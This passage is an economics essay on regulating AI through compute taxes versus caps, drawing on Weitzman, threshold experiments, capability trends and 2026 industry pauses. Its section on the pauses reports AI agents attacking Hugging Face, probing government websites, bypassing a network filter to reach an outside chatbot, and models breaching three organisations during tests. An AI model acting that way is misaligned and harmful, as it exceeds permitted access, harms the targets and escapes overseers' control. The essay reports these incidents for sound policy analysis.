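Suppose C'' is 1, so each further unit of restraint costs developers 1 more than the last, and every unit turns out to cost 10 more than the official expected. Under a cap, developers still give up the planned amount. Under a tax, they give up 10 units fewer, stopping where the last unit costs as much as the tax. They save the tax rate on each of those 10 units, plus another ½ × 10 × 10 = 50 in total. The public loses the tax rate on each of those units, because the official set the tax equal to the expected benefit. It also loses an extra sum that depends on how steeply the benefit of another unit rises as restraint falls short.

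| B'' | Developers' extra saving under the tax | Public's extra loss under the tax | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 50 | 5 | tax better by 45, or 0.45σ² |
| −3 | 50 | 150 | cap better by 100, or σ² |

An error of 10 in the other direction gives the same results.

Carbon dioxide resembles the upper row. One year's emissions change the total in the air by less than 1%, so the benefit of cutting a tonne is almost the same however many tonnes a country cuts that year. Many economists favour a carbon tax for this reason. In the factory example, the neighbours lose exactly 40 on every unit, so B'' is zero. The owner's gain on each unit turned out to be 20 higher than the government expected, and she made 80 units under the tax. A cap of 60 would have cost society 200, which is ½ × 20².

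A danger threshold resembles an extreme form of the lower row. Weitzman's examples include the level of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming, the level of defence that just neutralises an enemy's attack, and a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aeroplanes. Ordering airlines to supply the aeroplanes is inefficient, but offering a price per flight might bring disastrously few. He concluded that it is unwise to "fool around" with prices in such cases. He also noted that a tax can go disastrously wrong in many more situations than a cap.

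The formula assumes that errors about the cost of restraint are unrelated to errors about its benefit. With AI they are probably correlated. A breakthrough that lets developers do much more with each unit of compute makes restraint more expensive for them, and it may also make the systems they build more dangerous. Under a tax, they would then buy more compute just when the systems built with it may be more dangerous. Weitzman's correction subtracts the covariance of the two errors, divided by C''. In the upper row of the table, a covariance of more than 0.45σ² would make the cap the better choice, even though the harm rises gently.

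He also found that the number of companies matters, in the direction Lester supposed. A tax gets more of the restraint from the companies that can provide it cheaply, while separate quotas do not. In the lower row, if there are 20 companies whose costs vary independently, the tax outperforms separate quotas by about 0.43σ², where σ² is now the uncertainty about each company's costs. With five companies, its advantage is only 0.2σ². AI companies buy the same chips and use similar methods, so their costs probably rise and fall together. If the five companies' costs had a correlation of 0.5, quotas would outperform the tax by 0.4σ². Letting companies trade their quotas removes the tax's extra advantage, and the choice again depends on whether B'' or C'' is steeper.

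### Caps for sudden harms, taxes for gradual ones

Nobody seems to have put numbers for AI into Weitzman's formula, and nobody has measured the slopes it needs. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, by the Substack writer felipecalerof, comes closest to applying the formula. It reaches the same rule without mentioning Weitzman, favouring caps where harm jumps suddenly and taxes where it grows smoothly, and so proposes using both.

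A hard cap would limit how much compute a company could use for AI research each year, because loss of human control and catastrophic misuse might arrive abruptly. Below the cap, a progressive tax would slow the company down to give society time to adapt to changes that are manageable at a slower pace. A separate cap on the size of any one training run would stop a company from putting its whole allowance into a single model. By one estimate, final training runs use only about a tenth of research compute, so such a model could be much larger than usual. Companies with an approved safety case would get a larger allowance.

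felipecalerof explains why a government that wants no training run above 10²⁷ FLOP should forbid such runs instead of taxing them. It would have to guess the rate that would stop them. If the rate were too low it would have little effect, and if it were very high it would lose the flexibility that is the point of a tax. The essay sorts risks into sudden and gradual by how they seem likely to behave, though, and has no data on either. It also concedes that nobody knows where dangerous capabilities begin, and that people may not recognise the stage just before them, when preparation would do the most good, even while they are in it.

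The essay's main argument for taxes is that they price out the least valuable uses of compute and let the most valuable ones continue. A footnote makes an exception for cases where the companies willing to pay the most also bring the most risk. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities* (a title reused from Weitzman), studies the general problem. In Kang's model, the regulator knows the average harm per unit but not which buyers cause most of it, and chooses the policy whose worst case is least bad.

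Kang also answers Kaplow and Shavell's old objection that Weitzman compared a cap only with a flat tax, when a tax rate that varies with quantity can beat a cap. In Kang's model the regulator may use any schedule of prices, and a simple ceiling on each buyer's quantity is still best. In the worst case for a harmful good, the buyers who want it most also do the most harm, and they would pay a tax and keep buying. If the regulator knew that these buyers did the least harm per unit, a flat tax equal to the average harm would be best.

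Frontier companies are the keenest buyers of compute. If Lester is right, they also do the most harm per unit of compute, which suggests a cap. But Kang assumes that each buyer's harm rises in proportion to what it buys, so the model has no threshold at which harm jumps. A government that planned only for the worst case would also restrict many things that it now permits.

### What if nobody knows where the cliff is?

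A charge on AI can account for a catastrophic threshold even if nobody knows where the threshold lies. Suppose that a training run becomes catastrophic at some size between 100 and 200 units, that every size in between is equally likely to be the threshold, and that the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The actual harm from going one unit further is either zero or $1 trillion. But before anyone has entered the range, each unit in it has a 1% chance of triggering the catastrophe, and so adds $10 billion of expected harm. Expected harm therefore rises as smoothly as it does with carbon, and a flat charge of $10 billion per unit would reflect it.

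The charge would change as companies trained larger models. If somebody reached 150 units without disaster, the cliff would have to be among the remaining 50, so the next unit would carry a 2% chance of catastrophe and a charge of $20 billion. At 190 units the charge would be $100 billion. A second company that trained a model of 150 units would owe nothing, because that size would already be known to be safe. This example puts numbers on Lester's argument and shows how a price could take it into account.

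To calculate any of these charges, though, the government needs to know the range in which the cliff lies. If it were between 100 and 1,000 units, the initial charge would be about $1.1 billion instead of $10 billion. If some of the probability lay below 100, companies would already owe money for models they had been training without charge. Experts disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe, and they are no closer to agreeing on the size of model that would cause one.

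### Climate damage is not smooth either

Defenders of the comparison can answer that the climate has tipping points too, and most economists still support a carbon price. Polar ice sheets, for example, may have collapsed in the distant past when carbon dioxide was somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million, and it is now above 420. *Using Machine Learning to Compute Constrained Optimal Carbon Tax Rules* (2025) models a climate with a tipping point, and its results suggest that a simple tax works fairly well. A tax that depended only on total past emissions improved welfare by 0.42%, compared with 0.45% for one that also responded to tipping and to the carbon intensity of the economy.

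Weitzman himself became much less comfortable with such calculations. In *On modeling and interpreting the economics of catastrophic climate change* (2009), he argued that the chance of extreme damage may shrink too slowly as the damage grows, which statisticians call a fat tail. Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion, a 0.5% chance of losing $2 trillion, a 0.25% chance of losing $4 trillion, and so on. Each possibility adds $10 billion to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. If the chance instead fell to a quarter each time the loss doubled, the possibilities would add $10 billion, $5 billion, $2.5 billion and so on, for a total of $20 billion.

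In the fat-tailed case, the expected loss depends on the largest loss the economist counts. Counting losses up to about $1,000 trillion gives an expected loss of $110 billion, and counting up to about $1 million trillion gives $210 billion. Weitzman called his result the "dismal theorem", and he thought it made ordinary cost-benefit analysis less useful where nobody can confidently put a limit on the damage. He also found that this uncertainty could easily matter more than the discount rate, which is the subject of much of the argument over the social cost of carbon.

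William Nordhaus, who built the DICE model, objected that the theorem holds only under special assumptions about the tail and about people's dislike of risk. Weitzman replied in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technical form. Those ideas apply to AI at least as well as to the climate, since people fear that AI could cause human extinction.

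Another economist, Robert Pindyck, criticised the middle of the damage function as well as its tail. He argued in 2013 that modellers choose its shape more or less arbitrarily, because neither theory nor data shows what 5°C of warming would do to an economy. The same criticism applies to Growiec and Prettner's formula for AI, in which each doubling of consumption adds the same risk of extinction. Their choice of function rules out any sudden jump in risk.

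These criticisms narrow the gap between the two problems but don't provide a way to set a price on AI. Pindyck still supports a carbon tax, and he can because harm below the tipping points is well established. Heatwaves and rising seas already cause damage at today's level of warming, so a government would have reason to tax every tonne emitted even if it ignored the risk of catastrophe. For AI, catastrophic risk is the main reason for a tax, so if the size of that risk is uncertain, there is little left to base the rate on.

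### Choosing the target before the price

Some climate economists, including Nicholas Stern and Joseph Stiglitz, would set the carbon price from a warming limit instead of a damage function. Governments first choose the limit, such as the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. Warming rises almost in proportion to total emissions, so scientists can convert the limit into a maximum number of tonnes. Modellers then look for the price that would keep emissions within that maximum. Britain sets its official carbon values this way.

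To set a price that holds the factory owner to 60 units, the government has to know how much each unit is worth to her. The price needed is 40, but it would be 60 if each unit were worth 20 more to her. The government no longer has to know what the smoke does to the neighbours.

Officials could copy the first step for AI, for example by deciding that the chance of a catastrophe must stay below 1 in 1,000 over the next decade. They would have trouble with the second, because nobody has found a relation between FLOP and risk that resembles the one between tonnes of CO2 and degrees of warming. They could instead choose a quantity directly, as the AI Futures Project does when it limits yearly production of robots and compute. Working backwards from a target therefore leads to a cap, and officials would hardly need to calculate a price because an auction of permits would reveal one.

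A limit on training compute would also need a justification. The 2°C goal is partly a political choice, but governments settled on it after scientists had described what warming of 1.5°C, 2°C and 3°C would do to crops, coasts and coral reefs. A government that proposed to stop all training at 10²⁷ FLOP could not describe what would go wrong at 10²⁸, and its rivals might not believe that anything would.

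### Experiments with known and unknown thresholds

Economists have tested in the laboratory how people act when they must avoid a danger but don't know exactly where it begins. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) recruited 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and put them in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1 and contribute them to the group. The chips stood for cuts in emissions, and each one contributed paid every member €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15, which stood for a climate catastrophe.

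With the threshold at 150 chips, the group does best if everyone gives 15, and each student then leaves with €32.50. If nobody gives anything, each leaves with €16. The students first proposed a group target and made non-binding pledges, then decided in private how much to give. In some groups the threshold was exactly 150. In the others, the students knew only the range it lay in, and a computerised spinning wheel picked the number after they had contributed.

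| Threshold | Outcome in the ten groups | Students who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 150 | eight avoided the loss | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | four gave enough to be certain of avoiding it, six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | none avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | none avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | one gave itself a 7% chance, nine had none | 18% |

Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted a sharp break between the second row and the third. An expensive chip costs a student €1 and brings back €0.05, a net cost of €0.95. If the range is 10 chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50, so a student gains by giving the chip as long as the others do their part. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip is worth only €0.75. The chip's value equals its net cost when the range is about 15.8 chips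 wide (15 ÷ 0.95).

When nobody knows exactly where a threshold lies, the risk of crossing it is spread over a wide range, so each unit does a little expected harm. A government can charge its own companies for that harm, but the uncertainty removes the reason for separate countries to hold back. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett writes that when the threshold is known, the natural danger of crossing it is enough to enforce an agreement. When it is not known, Barrett and Dannenberg think countries need to create their own penalties, such as the Montreal Protocol's limits on trade with countries outside the treaty.

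The experiments suggest that research into where the danger from AI begins may do little for cooperation until it is quite precise. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 did not save a single group. Better tests of AI systems might have as little effect if they reduced the uncertainty but left it above the dividing line. Barrett and Dannenberg also warn that early signs of a tipping point can be false, fail to appear, or come too late to act on. The uncertainty is worse for AI than in the game, where the students knew that every number in the range was equally likely. In other experiments of this kind, cooperation suffered most when the players didn't know the odds, although groups did better if members showed early on that they were willing to contribute.

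The same formula gives some grounds for hope, because the dividing line moves outwards as the catastrophe gets worse. If the students had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the line would have been at about 158 chips, and even the range from 100 to 200 would have been narrow enough. Governments that expected AI to kill everyone beyond some point should therefore be willing to stop well short of it, even with a very poor idea of where it was. But a government that sees only a 1% chance that such a point exists would count only a hundredth of the loss. In an earlier experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg found that uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference to cooperation, but the players in that game had no reason to doubt that the threshold was real.

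These were small games with students, played once for real after some practice, and only ten groups faced each threshold. The result depended on the group's total chips, so if one student gave five too few, the others could make up the difference. That is a reasonable model of emissions, because their effect on the climate also depends on the total. But if the danger from AI depends on the most advanced system that anyone builds, restraint by nine countries cannot make up for a tenth that goes ahead.

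## Can a price or cap keep up with changes in AI capability?

Governments have set carbon prices badly and had time to fix them, as the EU did with its permits, because carbon dioxide builds up slowly and the right price rises only gradually. AI capability changes much faster. How much warning officials would get depends on whether capability rises steadily or in jumps, and there was evidence for both in 2025 and 2026.

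### A steady index and sudden gains

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the non-profit ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the same standard software that every model uses.

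The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also found a break from the trend in hacking ability. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that two models did better on cyber tasks than the trend it had drawn from earlier models.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, shows no such break. The top score rose from 142 in December 2024 to 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026, or roughly 15 points a year. The 167 belongs to GPT-6 Astra, the model that made the leap on the puzzle games.

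The two results are compatible. Suppose a task takes 50 steps in a row, one mistake ruins it, and developers halve the rate of mistakes at regular intervals.

| Chance of a mistake at each step | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 28% |
| 1.25% | 53% |
| 0.63% | 73% |

The left column improves steadily, while the right column goes from almost always failing to fairly reliable. Averaging also hides sudden gains. If an index covers 20 tests, and models go from failing to passing a different one each month, the index climbs by 5 points a month even though each test shows a sudden gain.

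Some of the gain on a test can also come from the software around the model. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize used software that kept the model's earlier reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes the jump in September weaker evidence of new intelligence, but it is a problem for a tax on training, because a change in settings can make a model far more capable after its developer has paid the tax.

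Even the index's steady growth depends partly on how its scale is built. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that each additional degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature, but that no measure of AI has equal steps like this. A rise from 150 to 165 on the index may be a bigger or smaller gain in real ability than the rise from 135 to 150.

The sudden gains matter more for catastrophic harm. Somebody breaking into a power company needs every step to work, so a model that gets nine-tenths of the way would do little damage. The index would be a better guide to gradual harms, such as the loss of office jobs, if those follow ability across many tasks.

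The index may not work as a warning either. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests that a model's score can't be used to predict which abilities will appear. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of text or code. OpenAI tracks its logarithm, and lower is better. GPT-3.5, which could hold a conversation, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4, which could reason step by step, scored about 0.91. Powerful abilities in hacking and mathematics emerged below 0.8, and Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand that they would appear at those scores. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects more surprises between 0.7 and 0.68, does not know what they will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

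A surprise of this sort may have become public in early December 2026. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz reports that American security agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in code-breaking and hacking, and that eight technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to new kinds of encryption. Writing before the details were clear, he takes this as a case of AI gaining abilities that people had not considered beforehand.

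### What happens in a two-year legislative cycle

The most quoted figure for the speed of change comes from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The UK institute estimates that the horizon for a stricter standard, 80% success, doubles every 4.2 months, and Anthropic also says roughly four months. At one doubling every four months, the horizon grows 64-fold in two years. If a legislature began work on a bill when models could do one-hour tasks and took two years to pass it, models would by then be able to do 64-hour tasks, more than a week and a half of full-time work.

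METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January on a larger set of tasks, and its results vary a good deal with the starting date.

| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | METR, models since 2019 | 13-fold |
| 4 months | UK institute and Anthropic | 64-fold |
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | about 290-fold |

The bottom row is probably too high, because in March METR corrected a mistake that had inflated the results of recent models by up to 20%.

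If the harm from a model rose in proportion to its time horizon, a tax that was right at the start of the two years would be less than 2% of the right amount at the end, even at the middle rate. Nobody has shown that harm follows the horizon, and the horizon estimates are themselves uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. For a four-month doubling time, a 10% change in either direction gives a range of 44-fold to 102-fold growth in two years. The estimates of individual horizons were much less certain, and one plausible kind of error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

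The technology writer Naam makes a stronger objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data that OpenAI and Google have published on the work their own staff give to AI, he calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's figure. If both were growing at the same speed, real work would reach today's benchmark level after five doublings, or 20 months. But Naam finds that from June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that models could handle at OpenAI grew far more slowly than forecast. A regulator who tightened a cap because of benchmark results would then be acting years too early.

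METR accepts part of this. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its hours are how long a capable newcomer with no background in the project would need, and that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse where the work calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

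Progress may also be speeding up. METR sent staff into Anthropic for eleven weeks, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. If time horizons also grew twice as fast, they would double every two months and grow about 4,000-fold in two years.

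That is a large claim, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the speed-up on METR's main measure falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR counts models from all developers. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's publicly visible gain came from catching up with its rivals. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR itself cautions that the measure covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth before late 2025 may have been unusually slow.

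METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, and guesses that about 80% of it now comes from using AI to do the research. This matters for a tax on compute whichever multiple is right, because officials who monitored only compute use in data centres would have missed the acceleration.

### Thresholds that move by themselves

A law can include rules for adjusting a price or cap automatically. Since 2019, the EU's carbon market has automatically held back permits from auction whenever the surplus in circulation grows too large, so legislators don't have to pass a new law each time a recession leaves companies with more permits than they need.

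An AI threshold could move with the frontier, as it does in Lester's sketch of a levy. Suppose a law covers every training run that uses at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. If the largest run used 10²⁶ FLOP, coverage begins at 10²⁵. Two years later the largest run uses 10²⁷, so coverage begins at 10²⁶, and a company that trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ is exempt. But if the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, the exempt model performs like one that would have taken 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the law began, more than four times the compute used in the largest run at that time.

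Such a rule keeps the number of regulated companies small and officials' attention on the leaders. It suits Lester's view that danger comes from whoever advances the frontier. It works badly if the danger lies in what a model can do, because a model can become exempt when a rival pulls ahead, just as its score falls under Mehta's system. A threshold that fell every year would cover the exempt model, but also a growing number of small developers.

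Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements rather than on compute, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor their models well enough to meet a stated goal. They would then set a new limit and a new goal. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* quotes him as wanting a standard that specifies "what concretely we'd need to achieve before going beyond it". Because the limit applies to the result of training, a developer who finds a method that needs less compute reaches it sooner and gains no exemption. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks this makes it a better basis for pacing than compute alone, but is not sure it is the right one.

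But the limit would cover only pre-training, and developers can improve a model a great deal afterwards. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured this improvement in models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. A cap on perplexity might therefore only halve the speed of progress. In the 64-fold example, tasks would grow about ninefold in two years, or between fourfold and 23-fold over Ivanov's range. He isn't sure the result holds for the leading closed models, or if a cap pushed companies to put all their effort into later training.

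A limit shared across companies would also need a shared test that nobody had trained on. OpenAI's scores come from a private sample of its own code, and other developers divide text into tokens differently.

### A regulator that can change the cap

Central banks change interest rates several times a year without asking parliament, and a standing AI regulator could adjust a cap in the same way. This would remove most of the two-year delay, but the regulator would still have to find out what was happening inside the companies.

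METR's work at Anthropic gives an idea of how long that takes. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there and held about 15 interviews, and METR says its view of the obstacles to further progress changed several times as it learned more. Its final estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the company's old speed. To return the company to that speed, a regulator would need to slow it by about a quarter at the low end and by two-thirds at the high end.

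A company that monitors its own thresholds can also fail to notice when it crosses one. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two, which its safety policy treats as an early warning. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the private version of that report that it might plausibly have passed that factor, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months later. By then Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models, according to dates in The Indian Express' *How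 is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

A public regulator could do better than METR in some ways. It could demand data continuously and act on secret evidence without publishing it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended the redactions by saying that the details would give other companies a roadmap for going faster. That is a reason to withhold the details from the public, but not from an official who has to set the cap.

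### The pauses of 2026

A government could instead keep a simple rule and stop everything when something goes wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, though no law required it.

OpenAI worked out by 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face the week before. On 18 August it announced that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after that run restarted.

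OpenAI reacted faster in September. An agent in training got past a network filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and within five days announced a pause on all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

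Disclosure was the slow step at Anthropic. On 30 July the company revealed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If AI capability doubles every four months, it would have gone through most of a doubling between April and the disclosure. Anthropic then halted outside hacking tests and suspended its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

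So a developer can stop within days of learning that something is wrong, far faster than a tax can change. But each of these pauses followed an incident, and the incidents were small enough for the companies to survive and study. Such pauses would do nothing about a dangerous ability that showed no sign beforehand.

The companies also chose what to stop and when to resume. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had added enough safeguards, and no outside body could overrule it. By 4 December, ten weeks after the September pause, users had access to GPT-6.2 Astra.

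## Can the harm from AI be cut without giving up the benefit?

In May 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. He said that AI might prove a more urgent threat than climate change, and that it was harder to give advice about. For the climate "you just stop burning carbon", but for AI "it's not at all clear what you should do", according to Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'*. Hinton still thought the possible benefit was so large that development should continue, with comparable resources going into safety, as he wrote in a tweet quoted in Daniel (2023), *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*.

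People can cut carbon emissions because they can get energy from other sources. An AI developer often has no such alternative, because the same training produces both useful and dangerous abilities. In August 2026 OpenAI reported "significant advancements in agentic coding and cybersecurity" in the model that became GPT-6 Astra, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. A system that is good at finding mistakes in code will also find the ones that let an intruder in, so a tax on training it falls on both uses. The developer is then like the factory owner before she had a clean process, who could reduce the harm only by making less. If the benefit can't be separated from the danger, someone has to decide how much danger to accept in return for it.

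### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, took up that question before he estimated how much to spend on safety. He supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run the AI, then stops and keeps the living standard it has reached. Another year is worthwhile as long as:

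δ × v ≤ g

Here δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. If δ is 1% and g is 10%, another year of AI brings an expected loss worth 6% of a year's consumption and a gain of 10%. The AI should run until v reaches 10, at which point the loss equals the gain.

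The value of a year of life, v, rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and extra years to enjoy their money matter more. How fast it rises depends on their risk aversion, γ. If γ is 1 (log utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, and v reaches 10 only when people consume 55 times as much as today. That takes 40 years, during which the chance of extinction is 33%. If γ is 2, v reaches 10 after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%. If γ is 3, it takes 2.4 years and the risk is about 2%.

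The 33% also depends heavily on the yearly risk, which Jones made up for illustration. At 2% a year, the risk from another year of AI is as bad as losing 12% of a year's consumption, while the benefit is only 10%, so society should never start, even with log utility. At 1.5%, the same formula implies that society should run AI for less than seven years instead of 40.

In a second version, the whole risk comes when the AI is switched on. Either everyone dies, or growth rises permanently from 2% to 10%. The table shows the largest risk worth taking, including for two cases in which AI does even more good.

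| Aversion to risk (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% |

The first column drops so steeply because wellbeing has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ at 2, and death counted as 0, life at today's consumption scores 6 and life with unlimited consumption scores 7. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would already raise the average future score to 6.5. Unlimited consumption therefore adds only 0.5 out of 7, which justifies a risk of death of up to one in 14, or 7.1%. With log utility there is no ceiling, so any risk short of certain death would be worth taking for unlimited consumption, a result Jones finds unappealing.

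The ceiling does not limit the benefit of longer lives. Jones assumes that people discount the future by 1% a year and that 1% of them die each year, which gives a total discount rate of 2%. If AI halves the death rate, the total rate falls to 1.5% and the future is worth a third more. The gamble then breaks even at a 25% chance of losing the future. Growth raises this break-even chance by only a few percentage points when γ is 2 or 3.

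So the case for accepting a large risk rests mostly on medical benefits, which people may be able to get more safely. In slides from August 2025, Jones asks whether developers should focus on narrow AI, for example for medical research. If narrow systems could halve the death rate by themselves, a riskier general system would add only growth. By Jones's formula, the largest risk worth taking for it would then fall from 29% to 4.3% if γ is 2, and from 27% to 1.6% if γ is 3. No one knows whether narrow systems could do that much.

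Growiec and Prettner similarly find in *The Economics of p(doom)* that the acceptable risk depends on γ. When γ is above 1, their planner tolerates very little risk of extinction, however much AI speeds up growth. Neither result determines the value of γ, though Jones points out that many economists prefer values above 1. He leaves out safety spending and the option of waiting until the risk is lower.

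### Whose gain and whose risk?

Jones's planner weighs everybody equally and gives them all the same attitude to risk, but real people would disagree about the gamble. Living standards in the least developed countries are about a fiftieth of America's. With log utility, a person that poor would want to start the AI at any yearly risk below about 4.8%, while the average American would refuse above 1.7%. Jones also suspects that the entrepreneurs who build AI tolerate more risk than the average person (Gilson 2024, *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*). They would be gambling with other people's lives as well as their own. His calculation also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse should accept less risk than his table allows.

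Giving more weight to future generations can either lower or raise the AI risk worth taking. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the largest risk worth taking for unlimited consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% (with γ at 2), because more is at stake. But if AI also halves the death rate, lowering the discount rate raises that maximum from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too.

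*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts only people who are already alive. They have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence cured ageing, and people died only at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds today, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it at a risk x of killing everyone raises their life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any risk below 97%. If the superintelligence added only 20 years to their lives, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal disease. If safety research lowers the risk over time, he finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years. Under many assumptions, he favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

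The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds this reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that the calculation leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. He also doubts its assumptions about what people want, and expects that most would refuse even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for the chance of living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should launch a superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

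A Pigouvian tax does not require consent either. The factory's neighbours still suffer 2,400 of harm under the tax, and the government keeps the revenue unless it chooses to compensate them. That is tolerable for smoke partly because the neighbours can be compensated, whereas nobody would be left to compensate after an extinction.

### Learning before adopting

Governments can also let AI into one industry at a time. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector either keeps an old technology or switches to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some sectors cannot switch back. Schools, for instance, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after finding that they harm learning. The more capable the technology has become by then, the more damage it does.

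Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that the technology is disastrous. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, that chance starts at 20%, and if the technology is disastrous, the disaster takes 20 years to appear on average. After 20 years without one, the chance has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. The sectors where a disaster would do the least harm should therefore adopt the technology first, and the others should follow at an increasing pace as the estimated risk falls. The example assumes that damage would be one to five times a sector's output and that half of the sectors could not switch back. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, it should take about 40 years to spread to every sector.

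If it grows 1.8 points faster, it should take almost 60. A more promising technology should spread more slowly because its potential damage also grows faster, and because so much of its benefit lies far in the future that a short delay loses little of it. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be small compared with what the technology produces.

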